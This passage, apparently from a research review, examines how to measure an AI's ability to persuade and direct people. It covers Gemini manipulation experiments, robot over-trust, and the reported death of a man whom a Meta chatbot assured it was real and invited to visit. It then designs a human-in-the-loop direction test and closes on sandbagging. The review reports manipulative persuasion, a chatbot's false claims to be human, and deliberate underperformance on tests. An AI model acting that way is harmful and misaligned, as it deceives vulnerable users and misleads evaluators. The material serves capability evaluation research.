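| Asked for financial advice | 17.0 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| Staked the bonus | 52.1 | 59.9 | 62.3 |
| Asked for health advice | 20.4 | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| Paid for the supplement trial | 9.7 | 9.9 | 11.0 |

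The difference between Gemini and the cards is statistically significant only for the petition and the staked bonus, and both results need careful interpretation. The researchers offered each participant the petition that matched their final view, and counted a signature only if it supported the side Gemini had argued for. So Gemini may have collected more signatures by changing people's minds, without making anyone more willing to act on their views. In the investment task, Gemini argued about which fund was better, not about whether to stake the bonus.

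Gemini changed participants' opinions much more than their actions. Among those who initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 62% and 65% after talking to the two versions of Gemini. That gap of 27 to 30 points shrank to 8 to 10 points for staking the bonus. In the health task, telling Gemini to manipulate people raised the share who changed which supplement they preferred from 41% to 55%, but hardly changed how many paid for one.

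How often Gemini used manipulative tactics was a poor guide to its success. In the policy task, a language model checked Gemini's replies for eight such tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had no such instructions. The instructed version got only slightly more signatures and almost exactly the same number of donations. The two versions didn't differ significantly on these or any of the other actions.

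Participants were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed another group or cast doubt on what people around them were saying. This doesn't prove that frightening people backfires, because Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the tactic and the failure. Akbulut and colleagues also ran many of these tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

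The count of tactics is also rough. The model that did the checking was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Such errors would tend to hide a real link between tactics and results. The study is still good evidence against substituting a count of tactics for measuring what people do.

Participants in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay, even though fewer of them became more convinced. A company that tested a model's persuasiveness by measuring only how it changed British people's opinions could therefore misjudge what the model would get people to do in other countries.

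### People who follow machines anyway

Research on robots comes closer to physical acts. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues found that people followed a robot's guidance during a staged emergency despite its earlier errors. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which builds on this research, concludes that people tend to trust such robots too much.

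With followers like these, high compliance may reflect their trust rather than the director's skill. Suppose one robot points to the right exit nine times in ten and another does so half the time. If people go wherever either robot points, both score 100% for compliance, and only a check of where people ended up will show that the first robot is better.

*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), however, reports that in earlier simulations people often went with the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Both findings can be right, because someone alone in a strange building has little guidance besides the robot, while someone in a crowd can see what everyone else is doing. A test with an isolated follower may therefore overstate how well the same director would do in a busy place. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on robots in evacuations, gives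 excessive trust as one reason to design robots that keep out of people's way instead of leading them.

A more recent experiment shows that a machine may need to do very little to persuade people. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) had 44 students do a short task on a computer and then told them that the experiment was over. While each student waited for course credit, a researcher in another room used a games controller to steer in a wheeled service table with a tablet on top. The table didn't speak. The tablet displayed a request to volunteer to fill in a 300-question questionnaire, with a chance to stop after every 25 questions.

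Of the 44 students, 32 took the first step and picked up the tablet, even though the set-up couldn't choose a better argument or respond to a refusal. But they were sitting in a robotics laboratory with nothing else to do, and some may have suspected that the experiment was still going on. No person made the same request for comparison, so the result also doesn't show whether the students were especially willing to oblige a robot. Half the students encountered a table 95 centimetres high and half encountered one 132 centimetres high, and those with the shorter table answered more questions. The text on the screen was the same, so its wording can't explain the difference.

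No experiment seems to have had a current AI model and a human each try to persuade people to do something physical. The kitchen and ultrasound tests involved physical acts, but participants had agreed to help before the first instruction. Staff at Andon Market had a financial reason to comply because they were paid. For now, the best evidence that models can persuade people comes from experiments that participants could complete without leaving their chairs. Machines that couldn't hold a conversation provide the best evidence that people will follow a machine.

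### A reported death

In August 2025, Reuters's *Love, lies, and AI* reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired man from New Jersey with cognitive impairments. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He hurried out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, fell, and died three days later. His daughter told Reuters that she could understand a company trying to hold a user's attention, but that "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane" (quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*).

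Two public registers differ in how cautiously they describe the case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) says the chatbot "allegedly" assured him it was real, and that his family and the transcripts reportedly suggest its messages contributed to his decision to travel. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary marked as AI-generated, says the chatbot convinced him to go and calls his death a direct consequence of its outputs.

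The cautious wording is better because some claims about the case have more support than others. Reporters can check what the chatbot wrote against the transcripts. The inference that its messages led him to set out is strong, since the invitation and the address both came from the chat. Saying that the chatbot caused his death goes further, because he died from a fall that might have happened on another journey. Whether Meta is responsible is a legal question that a news report can't settle.

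The case shows that a chatbot's messages can precede a demanding physical act, which none of the experiments showed, but it is much weaker evidence of persuasive skill. The accounts give no sign that the chatbot was trying to get him onto a train. The invitation may have been just part of a romantic role-play, and he was unusually likely to believe it. A single case also can't show how often such invitations succeed, because people who ignore them don't make the news.

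Short experiments would probably miss cases like this one. In the experiments described above, people typically talked to a stranger for seven to 14 minutes about a subject the researchers picked. They hadn't exchanged affectionate messages for weeks beforehand, and they had no reason to fear losing the other party if they said no. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion within existing relationships may work differently, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the contexts they didn't study.

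The experiments also screen out some of the people most at risk. Hackenburg and colleagues dropped participants who failed an attention check in the petition experiments and those who failed a test of engagement in the comparison with experts. These checks keep careless answers out of the data, but people with cognitive impairments might fail them too. Researchers are also unlikely to reach many such people by recruiting through survey websites.

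Even an experiment that excluded no one could easily miss a rare outcome. If 10,000 people talked to a chatbot and none of them did anything dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, that would be 30,000 people. Researchers can't ethically measure the true rate by inviting confused people to visit someone who doesn't exist, so they will have to rely mostly on records of past conversations.

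## How to design a test of direction

No test so far has had a current AI model and a human director each guide comparable strangers through the same physical job. Designing one mostly means deciding, before the test starts, which parts of the result to attribute to the director and which to the follower.

The example used from here on is a test that nobody has run. A woman walks into an office building she has never visited, wearing an earpiece and glasses with a camera. A box somewhere on the second floor holds twelve wooden and metal parts, seven of which fit together to make a shoebox-sized stand with no obvious use. An AI has 45 minutes to direct her to find the box, build the stand, and put it on a particular shelf on another floor. Only the AI has a photo of the finished stand, a photo of the shelf with a mark where the stand should go, and a sentence about where the box is.

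### Keeping the goal with the director

The researchers tell only the AI the goal. The woman has agreed only to follow harmless instructions for an hour for a fixed fee, which she gets whether or not the stand reaches the shelf. A bonus for success would give her a reason to work out the goal for herself. With a fixed fee she may not try very hard, but many people who run errands for others don't either.

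Hiding the photos isn't enough to prevent goal leakage, because a person with a box of parts that fit together will probably start fitting them together. A target location is easier to hide. In *OAA* (2026), a study of spoken guidance, a guide in another room directed a "pilot", who either moved in person or steered a drone, towards a sphere with a radius of 15 centimetres. The sphere existed only on the guide's screen, so the pilot had to rely on the guide's words to find it. The mark on the shelf can work the same way if it appears only in the director's photo and the stand has to end up within 15 centimetres of it.

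The test works better if the obvious guess about the object is wrong. *Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Byron, Koller and colleagues, 2009) describes a treasure hunt in which computer programs guided people through a virtual building by text. The organisers added buttons that did nothing or set off an alarm, so players needed to know exactly which button the program meant. The box of parts can include decoys too. It holds five spare parts, and the seven useful ones fit together in four different ways. The building has six suitable shelves, which makes 24 possible goals, and the researchers draw one at random for each follower. Someone who guesses has about a 4% chance of being right, and usually reveals that she is guessing by building the wrong stand. The random draw also protects the test from participants who have heard about it from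 a friend.

The director may still tell the participant to find the kitchen, even though this relies on her knowing what a kitchen looks like. This isn't leakage, because the director chose the step and a human director could choose it too. It would be leakage if she set off for the kitchen before anyone had mentioned it. If she asks what the stand is for, the director can say she'll find out at the end, so it doesn't need to lie. Afterwards, the researchers ask her what she thought the goal was and when she first thought so.

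### How literally the follower obeys

The director will look worse than it would with an ordinary person if the follower takes every word literally, and better if the follower improvises. A simulated follower can work from a long list of rules, but a slightly nervous stranger will remember about three. The instructions on a human follower's card might be to do what the director asks unless it seems unsafe, to ask if anything is unclear, and not to do anything without being asked.

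The hardest part of the design is deciding what the follower can ask. The two-member version of the robot-arm test limited questions to a fixed list. In *OAA* and the treasure hunt, the follower couldn't ask any, which prevents leakage through questions but also keeps a confused follower from getting an explanation.

Restricting how followers move can also make the job too easy. In the first treasure hunt, players moved in fixed steps, so a program could do well with instructions such as "move three steps forward". Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues' *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* describes a second round in which players could move freely. The programs' success rates ranged from 18% to 73% in the first round and from 3% to 47% in the second. The virtual buildings were also more complex in the second round, so free movement can't explain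 the whole drop.

The stand test should therefore allow ordinary movement and questions, and record both. If the woman asks whether the director means the long part with the hole, her question suggests its own answer, and she has done some of the identifying herself. A reviewer who doesn't know who was directing could mark each question as open or leading. If the AI's followers ask many more leading questions than the human directors' followers do, part of the AI's success is due to its followers.

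The director needs to be able to interrupt the person being directed. *RealWebAssist* (2025) had participants guide someone who was operating a computer for them, giving one instruction at a time and waiting until the operator had carried it out. This keeps the records tidy because each instruction has one result. In a building, the same rule would prevent the director from stopping someone who is walking past the right door.

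### Scoring progress and rescues

The main outcome should simply be whether the right stand is on the right shelf within 45 minutes and the director has said that the job is finished. The director may say this only once. *Talk the Walk* (2018), in which a guide had to work out where a "tourist" was in New York, ended a trial only after three wrong claims that the tourist had arrived. If this test allowed three guesses among six shelves, guessing would find the right one half the time.

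Recording only whether each person succeeded loses a lot of information, especially when most people fail. In Active Site's trial, for example, only nine of 153 people finished all the core tasks. Koller and colleagues divided their treasure hunt into phases and recorded where each unsuccessful game ended. The vast majority ended at the very beginning, so the overall success rate was a poor measure of how well the programs handled later phases. The stand test could have four milestones: reaching the box, picking out the seven parts, assembling them and placing the stand.

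If the woman hasn't found the box after 15 minutes, a member of staff can bring it to her. Her session then counts as a failure on the main outcome, but she still gets to try the assembly. Without this rule, the researchers could compare assembly only among people who had found the box, and the few who found it with a weak director might be unusually capable. The first treasure hunt's results have a similar problem. One program's players took 129 seconds on average, while players of the two most successful programs took about 175. But these averages include only players who finished, and only 40% of the faster program's players did, compared with 71% and 73% for the other two. The players who would have been slow may not have finished.

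Counting the follower's steps can also mislead. Byron and colleagues cite experiments in which human directors sent the follower to a different spot to make an object simpler to describe. Deducting points for extra walking would count this as a mistake.

Staff will sometimes have to step in, so they need rules for this before the first session. Yang and colleagues counted a task as completed only if it met a checklist written in advance and nobody had intervened. For the stand, staff should log the time of each intervention, their exact words, the reason, and the director's last instruction. They also need a rule for technical faults, because if they decided case by case, they would be tempted to excuse the failures they found unfair. For example, if the camera fails before the first instruction, they start again with a new follower, and if it fails later, the session counts as a failure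 whoever is directing.

### The comparison arms

To find out what the AI contributes, the researchers randomly assign each follower to one of five groups, or arms.

| Arm | What the follower has | What a comparison with the AI arm shows |
|---|---|---|
| No director | A silent earpiece and the box | What direction adds to guesswork |
| Written instructions | Fixed steps, read aloud on request | What watching and correcting add to a good plan |
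| Ordinary internet | Both photos and a phone with web search | Whether it would be enough to tell someone the goal |
| Human director | A person who speaks through the earpiece | How far the AI falls short of a person, or exceeds one |
| AI director | The AI, through the same earpiece | |

The arm with no director is worth paying for because it is the best check for goal leakage. Hardly anyone in it should succeed, so if clearly more than 4% of these followers put the right stand in the right place, something in the building or the box is revealing the goal.

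For the written instructions, someone who has walked the route writes the steps and tries them out. The AI's synthetic voice then reads them through the same earpiece. *Generative Tutorial* similarly used the same steps, narration, layout and controls when it compared guidance made from the user's own workspace with guidance made in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends interfaces that are identical apart from the AI's help. Otherwise the AI may get credit for the effect of a better device. If people do better with the AI than with steps known to be correct, the likely reason is that the AI corrects them as they go. If they do worse, the AI's plan or its corrections could be at fault, and also testing steps written by the AI would help to show which.

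In the internet arm, unlike the AI arm, the follower has a search engine and knows the goal. This arm tests whether someone who wants a job done needs a director at all. Researchers could separate the effect of knowing the goal from the effect of the help by adding a group who see the photos and have the AI. The stand should include a knot or fitting that people can look up, since the stand itself is invented and the internet contains nothing about it.

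People in this arm may also use AI without permission. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, because a control group can easily get access to AI. Their suggestions included locked-down laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty afterwards, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI. Researchers running a test also have to decide whether AI answers in search results count as part of the ordinary internet.

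A human director uses the same video, photos and earpiece as the AI. If human directors succeed 80% of the time and the AI 50%, the AI's shortfall is 30 points. The channel, the followers and the building probably account for much of the human directors' 20% failure rate. Gargett, Garoufi and colleagues collected material for such a comparison in *The GIVE-2 Corpus of Giving Instructions in Virtual Environments* by having people guide one another through the virtual treasure hunt with typed instructions. Kraut and colleagues varied the channel between two people in their bicycle-repair experiment, removing the video for some pairs and reducing the audio quality for others. Doing the same in a test of direction would show how much of the human directors' failure comes from the equipment.

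A cheaper substitute is to mark the AI's instructions against standards written for people. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), an AI took over a job that trained staff had done in earlier studies and explained the procedure to 100 participants. Raters scored its conversations with a rubric developed for training those staff. The scores are good evidence about the quality of the explanations, but every participant worked with the AI, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with a person.

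Results also depend on who the human directors are, since a building manager will probably do better than a student. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for researchers to report the number and qualifications of the people in a human baseline, how they were recruited, and what resources they had.

A deliberately bad director is worth including in the pilot. One team in the first treasure hunt submitted a program that told players only whether they were getting warmer or colder, and the organisers included it to check that their method could detect an obviously poor strategy. The program's 18% success rate was the lowest of the five. If such a director scores about as well as a competent human in the stand test, the researchers should fix the test before using it on an AI.

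### Blinding when the voice gives the AI away

A follower who thinks she is talking to a machine may trust it more or less than she would a person, however good its instructions are. It is hard to hide from followers that they are talking to a machine. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had a video conversation with an AI agent said they realised within ten seconds that it was an AI. They mentioned its movements and facial expressions, as well as its voice and the delay before it replied. The question revealed that they had been talking to an AI, so some may have exaggerated how quickly they noticed.

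Voice alone is a strong clue to whether a director is human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real conversations between people to be human 87% of the time in English, while every AI speech system scored below 50%. Scripts that closely resembled human conversation also scored lower than real people when a synthetic voice read them. These results suggest transcribing the human director's words and having the AI's synthetic voice speak them, so that both directors sound equally artificial.

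Another approach is to make both directors sound human. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, had a person repeat a chatbot's words aloud while talking to someone face to face. Most participants who didn't know about the arrangement never sensed that they were dealing with a machine. *The Body That Speaks*, a later review, reports that participants tended to think the speaker was acting or had something like social anxiety, and attributes this impression to the chatbots. In the stand test, a reader who doesn't know where the words come from could speak for both directors. That would sound more natural, but it requires a reader for every session, and the reader might unintentionally improve a badly phrased instruction through tone or emphasis.

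Reply times can also reveal that a director is an AI, although *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) found that they weren't a reliable clue in text chats. Researchers running the test could hold every reply until three seconds have passed. This hides the difference but also removes the faster director's advantage, so a smaller group should work with natural delays.

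At the end, followers guess whether a person or an AI directed them. With 40 followers in each of these two arms, random guessing would usually produce between 39% and 61% correct answers, and a much higher figure would mean the disguise had failed. Followers with written steps or a silent earpiece will know that nobody is directing them, but the person who judges the finished stand can work from a photo that doesn't reveal which arm the follower was in.

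Whether researchers should hide the AI depends on what they want to know. Paskov and colleagues point out that people's expectations can count either as a distortion or as part of how AI works in actual use. Disguising both directors makes sense when the aim is to compare the quality of their instructions. If researchers want to predict what would happen if a company deployed the AI, they should use the AI's own voice and tell followers that it is an AI.

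### How many followers

The number of followers depends on how big a difference the test needs to detect. Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, meaning that if the difference is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it. They also usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none. If one arm succeeds at a rate of *p*₁ and the other at *p*₂, each arm then needs about

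*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose that 30% of followers succeed with written steps and 60% with the AI. The formula then gives (7.84 × 0.45) / 0.09, or about 40 people per arm. If the task is so hard that the rates are 5% and 10%, the AI still doubles the success rate, but each arm needs about 430 people. The difference is a sixth as large, which alone would require 36 times as many people, but outcomes vary less when success rates are near zero, which reduces that to about 11 times as many.

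The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. Split into two arms of 55, a study that size could detect a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60%, but a rate of 5% would have to more than quadruple, to about 23%, for the study to detect the change. It is therefore worth piloting the stand until written steps work for roughly a third of people.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. The two examples would then need more people, about 67 and 730 per arm. That seems reasonable for a result that might influence a decision about releasing a model, but excessive for an exploratory study.

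Comparing the AI with human directors may also take more people, because their results could be close. To distinguish a rate of 75% from one of 85%, the researchers would need about 250 people per arm. With five arms there are ten pairs to compare, so they should choose one main comparison in advance.

### Followers who learn, and buildings that differ

A test needs fewer followers if each person tries several directors, because each follower serves as their own comparison. But followers learn from one attempt to the next. Bellos and colleagues used all six possible orders of their three conditions and still warned that earlier attempts could have influenced later ones. *Generative Tutorial* avoided some of this influence by having each person do each task only once.

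New parts wouldn't solve the problem for the stand, because after one session the woman already knows part of the goal: these sessions involve building something and putting it on a shelf. For the main comparison, each follower should take part only once.

Human directors learn as well. By the tenth session in a building, a person knows where the kitchen is, while an AI that starts fresh each time doesn't. One solution is to use eight buildings and eight human directors, and have each director work with five followers, each in a different building. The AI also directs 40 followers, five in each building.

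Every arm should run in every building. Success in the virtual treasure hunt varied with the building and with players' command of English, and these differences affected some programs more than others. If each arm instead had its own buildings, with ten followers in each, and differences between buildings accounted for a tenth of the variation in success, the standard correction would multiply the required sample by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The 40 people per arm would become 76.

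Before assigning followers to arms, the researchers should measure how well each one understands spoken instructions and assembles things, then divide people with similar scores evenly between the arms. The assembly exercise used for this measurement shouldn't resemble the stand. The results for each arm should include everyone in it who started a session, even those who quit. If the AI annoys its less patient followers into leaving, removing them from the results would make the AI look better than it is.

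### Consent without giving the test away

Participants who know that a study tests whether an AI can direct them may resist to prove that it can't, or comply to be helpful. Withholding that purpose means deceiving them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises telling participants about AI involvement, and calls for ethics board approval and a debriefing if a study uses deception.

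The stand test doesn't require an outright lie. The consent form states that either a person or an AI will give harmless instructions, that a camera will record the session, and that the researchers will explain the purpose at the end. The woman agrees to *incomplete disclosure*, meaning she accepts that the researchers are withholding something. People who dislike this won't sign up, so the volunteers may be more obedient than the public. Those who do sign up may spend the session trying to work out what is being withheld.

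Review by an ethics board takes time, during which the AI may become outdated, and limits the test to requests the board will accept. The stand will never show how people react when an AI pushes them to do something that seems wrong, and no responsible study could fill that gap by frightening strangers.

At the debriefing, the researchers explain the goal, reveal who was directing and let the woman withdraw her recording. She may then tell her friends, which is another reason to change the goal for each follower. The researchers can compare early and late sessions in the arm with no director to see whether later followers had already heard about the test.

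Participants can end the session immediately by using a stop word, and they still get their fee. This makes quitting easier for them than for an employee or someone who doesn't want to seem rude. But it may also make them more willing to follow odd instructions, because they know they can stop. The researchers could report how many participants used the word, though that number wouldn't show which effect was stronger.

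A safety monitor watches the video and can speak over the director if, for example, it tells the follower to stand on a swivel chair. Followers probably trust the director more when they know somebody is watching, which may also have been true of the students who filled in a questionnaire for a wheeled table in a robotics laboratory. The monitor should stay out of sight and speak only about danger, since even a pause could hint that the director has made a mistake. The researchers should decide in advance how many dangerous instructions would stop the whole study.

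Building the stand is a proxy task, and its harmlessness limits what the test can show. An AI that can direct someone to build the stand might or might not be able to direct a more delicate job. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about misuse, noting that a study finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal can't rule out uplift on the others.

The followers have also accepted payment to do as they are told, so the stand test measures direction much more than persuasion. The researchers could learn something about persuasion by having the director ask the woman, at the end, to spend ten unpaid minutes carrying the empty box downstairs. The ethics board would have to approve this in advance, and she must be free to refuse. The AI and human directors should make the request equally often so that the researchers can compare them.

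### Elicitation, delay and cost

A low score may mean that the AI is a poor director or that the researchers used it badly. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training used to draw out a model's best performance. For the stand, a team could spend a few weeks in practice buildings, with different parts, trying to improve the AI's results. They might prompt it to ask for a slow look around each new room and a close-up of each part, which the model in the London flat rarely did. They could also let it keep notes about where the woman has been. They would then stop making changes and run the test in new buildings, because a prompt adjusted to the test building would make the AI seem more capable than it is. Human directors should have practice sessions too.

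The model must also stay the same throughout the test. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that what was supposedly the same model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that researchers who don't notice such a change are "comparing apples and oranges". The researchers should use a fixed version if the developer offers one, and run all five arms over the same weeks in case the model changes anyway.

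Readers need to know the prompt, the tools and the number of practice sessions to tell whether an AI that failed was near its limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports with the *STREAM* standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few entirely. It would also help to report results with a plain prompt, since that is what an ordinary user would type.

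Delay matters more when the follower is walking down a corridor than when she is working at a bench. If the AI takes four seconds to react and she walks at 1.2 metres per second, she will be nearly five metres past a door by the time she hears the instruction to go through it. A good prompt can partly make up for this, for example by having the AI tell her to stop at each junction. Researchers should report both the typical and the longest delay, because one long silence may lead the follower to start deciding for herself what to do.

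Most of the money goes on people. If each session costs $150 in fees and staff time (an invented figure), five arms of 40 followers cost $30,000, while five arms of 430 cost $322,500. A task of moderate difficulty saves far more than cheaper equipment would, because it needs fewer followers.

### Starting with a simulated follower

A simulated follower is good enough for choosing between prompts, finding obvious faults and deciding whether an AI is worth testing on people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI that works in a team with people, in which researchers test the AI first alone, then with simulated partners, and finally with real participants when it is close to deployment. The paper warns that simulated people probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, bias and the variety of real users.

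For the stand, the team could build a virtual office, test 20 versions of the prompt in it several hundred times each, and then try the best two in real buildings. The virtual office will be most informative while the AI still gets lost or picks the wrong parts, because the simulated follower in *InteractiveWorld* matched people under roughly those conditions. Once the AI rarely makes these mistakes, the result depends more on whether a person can tie the knot, hear the instruction over a noisy lift or put up with a third trip to the same corridor. A simulated follower can't show whether people would manage these things, or whether they would agree to a request they could refuse.

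Simulation can also make the first real sessions safer. The researchers can read through thousands of simulated sessions for instructions that could hurt someone, such as reaching behind a live socket or carrying the stand downstairs in both hands. If the AI gives one such instruction per 200 simulated sessions, they should expect about one in a full trial where it directs all 200 sessions. They can then fix the prompt before anyone puts on the earpiece.

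## What results would show a meaningful ability to direct people

An AI's ability to direct people can mean that its instructions work when a willing person follows them, or that it can get people to act who are reluctant or don't know what they are contributing to. The stand test mostly measures the first ability. The two need separate scores because a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

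### Good instructions and willing strangers

Success at guiding ultrasound scans doesn't help to predict success at raising donations, or vice versa. Testing only one ability can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model writes excellent instructions but unpersuasive messages, so 5% of strangers agree to do a job and 90% of those finish it. Another writes persuasive messages but unclear instructions, so 60% agree and 30% of those finish. Among volunteers who have already agreed, the first model succeeds three times as often. Among strangers, its success rate is 4.5%, compared with 18% for the second. If offering a fee gets 80% of strangers to agree to the job, whichever model is used, the first does better again, at 72% compared with 24%.

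The two abilities may still improve together, since both depend on understanding what a person has just said. Nobody seems to have measured both in the same models on physical tasks, so the link could be stronger than these examples suggest.

People may willingly do an errand that they would refuse if they knew its purpose. A courier, for example, may carry a parcel for a normal fee without the AI having to persuade her. Researchers could measure this by asking two groups to do the same errand and telling only one group its purpose. If 70% of the uninformed group and 20% of the informed group agree, the 50-point difference comes from not knowing the purpose. Any human employer could exploit that ignorance too, so the AI's specific contribution would be how well it can divide a job into errands that seem ordinary.

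### How much of the gap the AI closes

For instructions, one possible score compares the AI with two of the other arms in the test, the one with no director and the one with human directors:

score = (AI result − no-director result) / (human-director result − no-director result)

Suppose a job is easier to guess than the stand, so 20% of followers complete it with no director, 70% with a human director and 55% with the AI. The AI adds 35 percentage points and a human adds 50, so the AI's score is 35/50, or 0.7. A score of 0 means the AI adds nothing, and 1 means it matches the human directors. A negative score means followers do better on their own than with the AI.

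The score is much less precise than it looks, because all three rates are uncertain. With 40 followers in each arm, a score of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.1. The score can also be misleading when the rates are accurate, as these invented cases show.

| Case | No director | Human director | AI director | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job above | 20% | 70% | 55% | 0.70 |
| Small gap | 60% | 70% | 67% | 0.70 |
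| Weak human directors | 20% | 30% | 35% | 1.50 |
| Easy to direct | 20% | 98% | 96% | 0.97 |

When the gap is small, a little luck changes the score a lot. If one more follower out of 40 succeeds with the AI, the score rises by 0.05 in the first case and by 0.25 in the second. With weak human directors, an AI can score 1.5 while failing almost two-thirds of the time. When a job is easy to direct, nearly every competent director will score close to 1, so a high score there is little evidence of ability on harder jobs. Researchers should therefore publish the three rates alongside the score.

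Scores from different tests aren't comparable. In Butter-Bench, the robot does nothing without commands, so the result without a director is zero. The best model succeeded 40% of the time and people 95%, for a score of 0.42 (40 / 95). Claude Fable 5.1 also scores 0.42 in *InteractiveWorld*, where the simulated follower completed nothing without help, but its score there is relative to a perfect director, which is a harder standard than three people steering a robot.

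The score an AI needs depends on the job. A hospital that wants an AI to direct an urgent procedure might reasonably reject anything below 1. Someone who can run a thousand copies of the AI and needs only a few jobs to succeed might accept 0.3, because skilled human directors are scarce and charge by the hour.

### Extra compliance at a stated cost

A raw compliance rate is poor evidence of persuasion because people agree to many requests without being persuaded. When a silent wheeled table presented 44 students with a questionnaire on a tablet, 32 of them picked up the tablet. If an AI that talked to the students had got 33 to do the same, its conversation would explain almost none of their compliance.

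The measure should be how many more people act when the AI asks than after a neutral request, such as a short note stating the task. A second comparison, with a human making the same request, shows whether the AI adds anything to what people can already do. Suppose the request is to spend ten minutes carrying a box up four flights of stairs, unpaid. If 30% do it after reading a note, 45% when a person asks and 50% when the AI asks, the AI adds 20 points over the note and 5 over the person. The formula for sample sizes gives about 90 people per arm to detect the 20-point difference and about 1,560 to detect the 5-point one. Few tests could therefore show that the AI persuades people better than a human does, although most could show that it persuades them.

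Results have to account for the time and effort a task takes, since a 20-point rise in compliance shows more influence if people are giving up a Saturday than if they are holding a door. Researchers could vary the length of the task and report compliance at two, 20 and 60 minutes. They could also express the effect in money. If half of the people accept a task for £10 after reading a neutral note, and half accept it for £4 after talking to the AI, the conversation has about the same effect as paying each person £6 more.

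Even so, an average over everybody may reveal little about reluctant people, because the AI may only be reminding those who were nearly willing, as the petition experiments suggest. A study could test this by sending everyone the neutral note first and keeping only those who decline. Half of them would then get a second note, and the other half would talk to the AI. The second note controls for people who change their minds simply because they were asked twice. An ethics board would probably limit how hard the AI could push, so the study would give a conservative estimate of what an unrestrained model could do.

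### What would make a positive finding stronger

A high score in one building could come from a lucky choice of building. The European Commission (2025) has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to its glossary, developers can support a claim that a result holds outside the test by documenting how the test differs from the real world and how varied its settings are. A test of whether an AI can direct people should therefore use new buildings and new followers, and report results for each building separately. An AI that succeeds 90% of the time in half the buildings and 20% in the other half averages 55%, which is a poor guide to how it will do in the next building.

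If success falls faster with task length than a constant error rate per step would predict, the AI is probably losing track of where it is in the task. An AI that succeeds without having to recover from an error may be good at directing people or may just have had an easy task. Researchers can therefore plant errors, for example by locking a door on the route or swapping a part, and count how many the AI notices and repairs.

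Directing several people at once is harder because all of them have to do their part. If a job needs five people and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, all five succeed only 33% of the time. If the director notices each failure and finds one equally reliable replacement, each part gets done 96% of the time and the whole job 82% of the time. A high success rate with several people would therefore be strong evidence that the AI can monitor others and change its plans. It would also be directly relevant to the worry about harmless-looking errands, which can't be tested with only one follower.

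Finally, the finding should hold when researchers count sessions in which staff helped as failures. In the example with a score of 0.7, the AI succeeded with 22 of 40 followers. If staff had helped in six of those 22 sessions, counting the six as failures would lower the success rate to 40% and the score to 0.4. Researchers should report both scores, since some of the six might have succeeded without help.

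### What would make a null result convincing

An AI may fail to direct people because of the equipment, so a null result is informative only if human directors succeed over the same channel. The test must also leave room for the AI to improve participants' performance or increase their compliance. If 95% of people do a favour after reading a note, hardly anyone is left for the AI to persuade.

Easy tasks are also useful tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it complies with EU and Californian law, notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, although passing them doesn't prove that the model has it. Directing someone to a kitchen is one such evaluation. An AI that can't do it with good prompting probably can't direct a complicated repair either. Failing at the repair would rule out less, because the AI might still be able to direct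 many simpler jobs.

Good prompting can be hard to guarantee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main plan for managing severe risks, treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI tests with the best available tools and with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons. It also studies *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. When researchers test whether a model can direct people, a refusal or deliberate underperformance could look like inability, so they need to read the transcripts of failed sessions.

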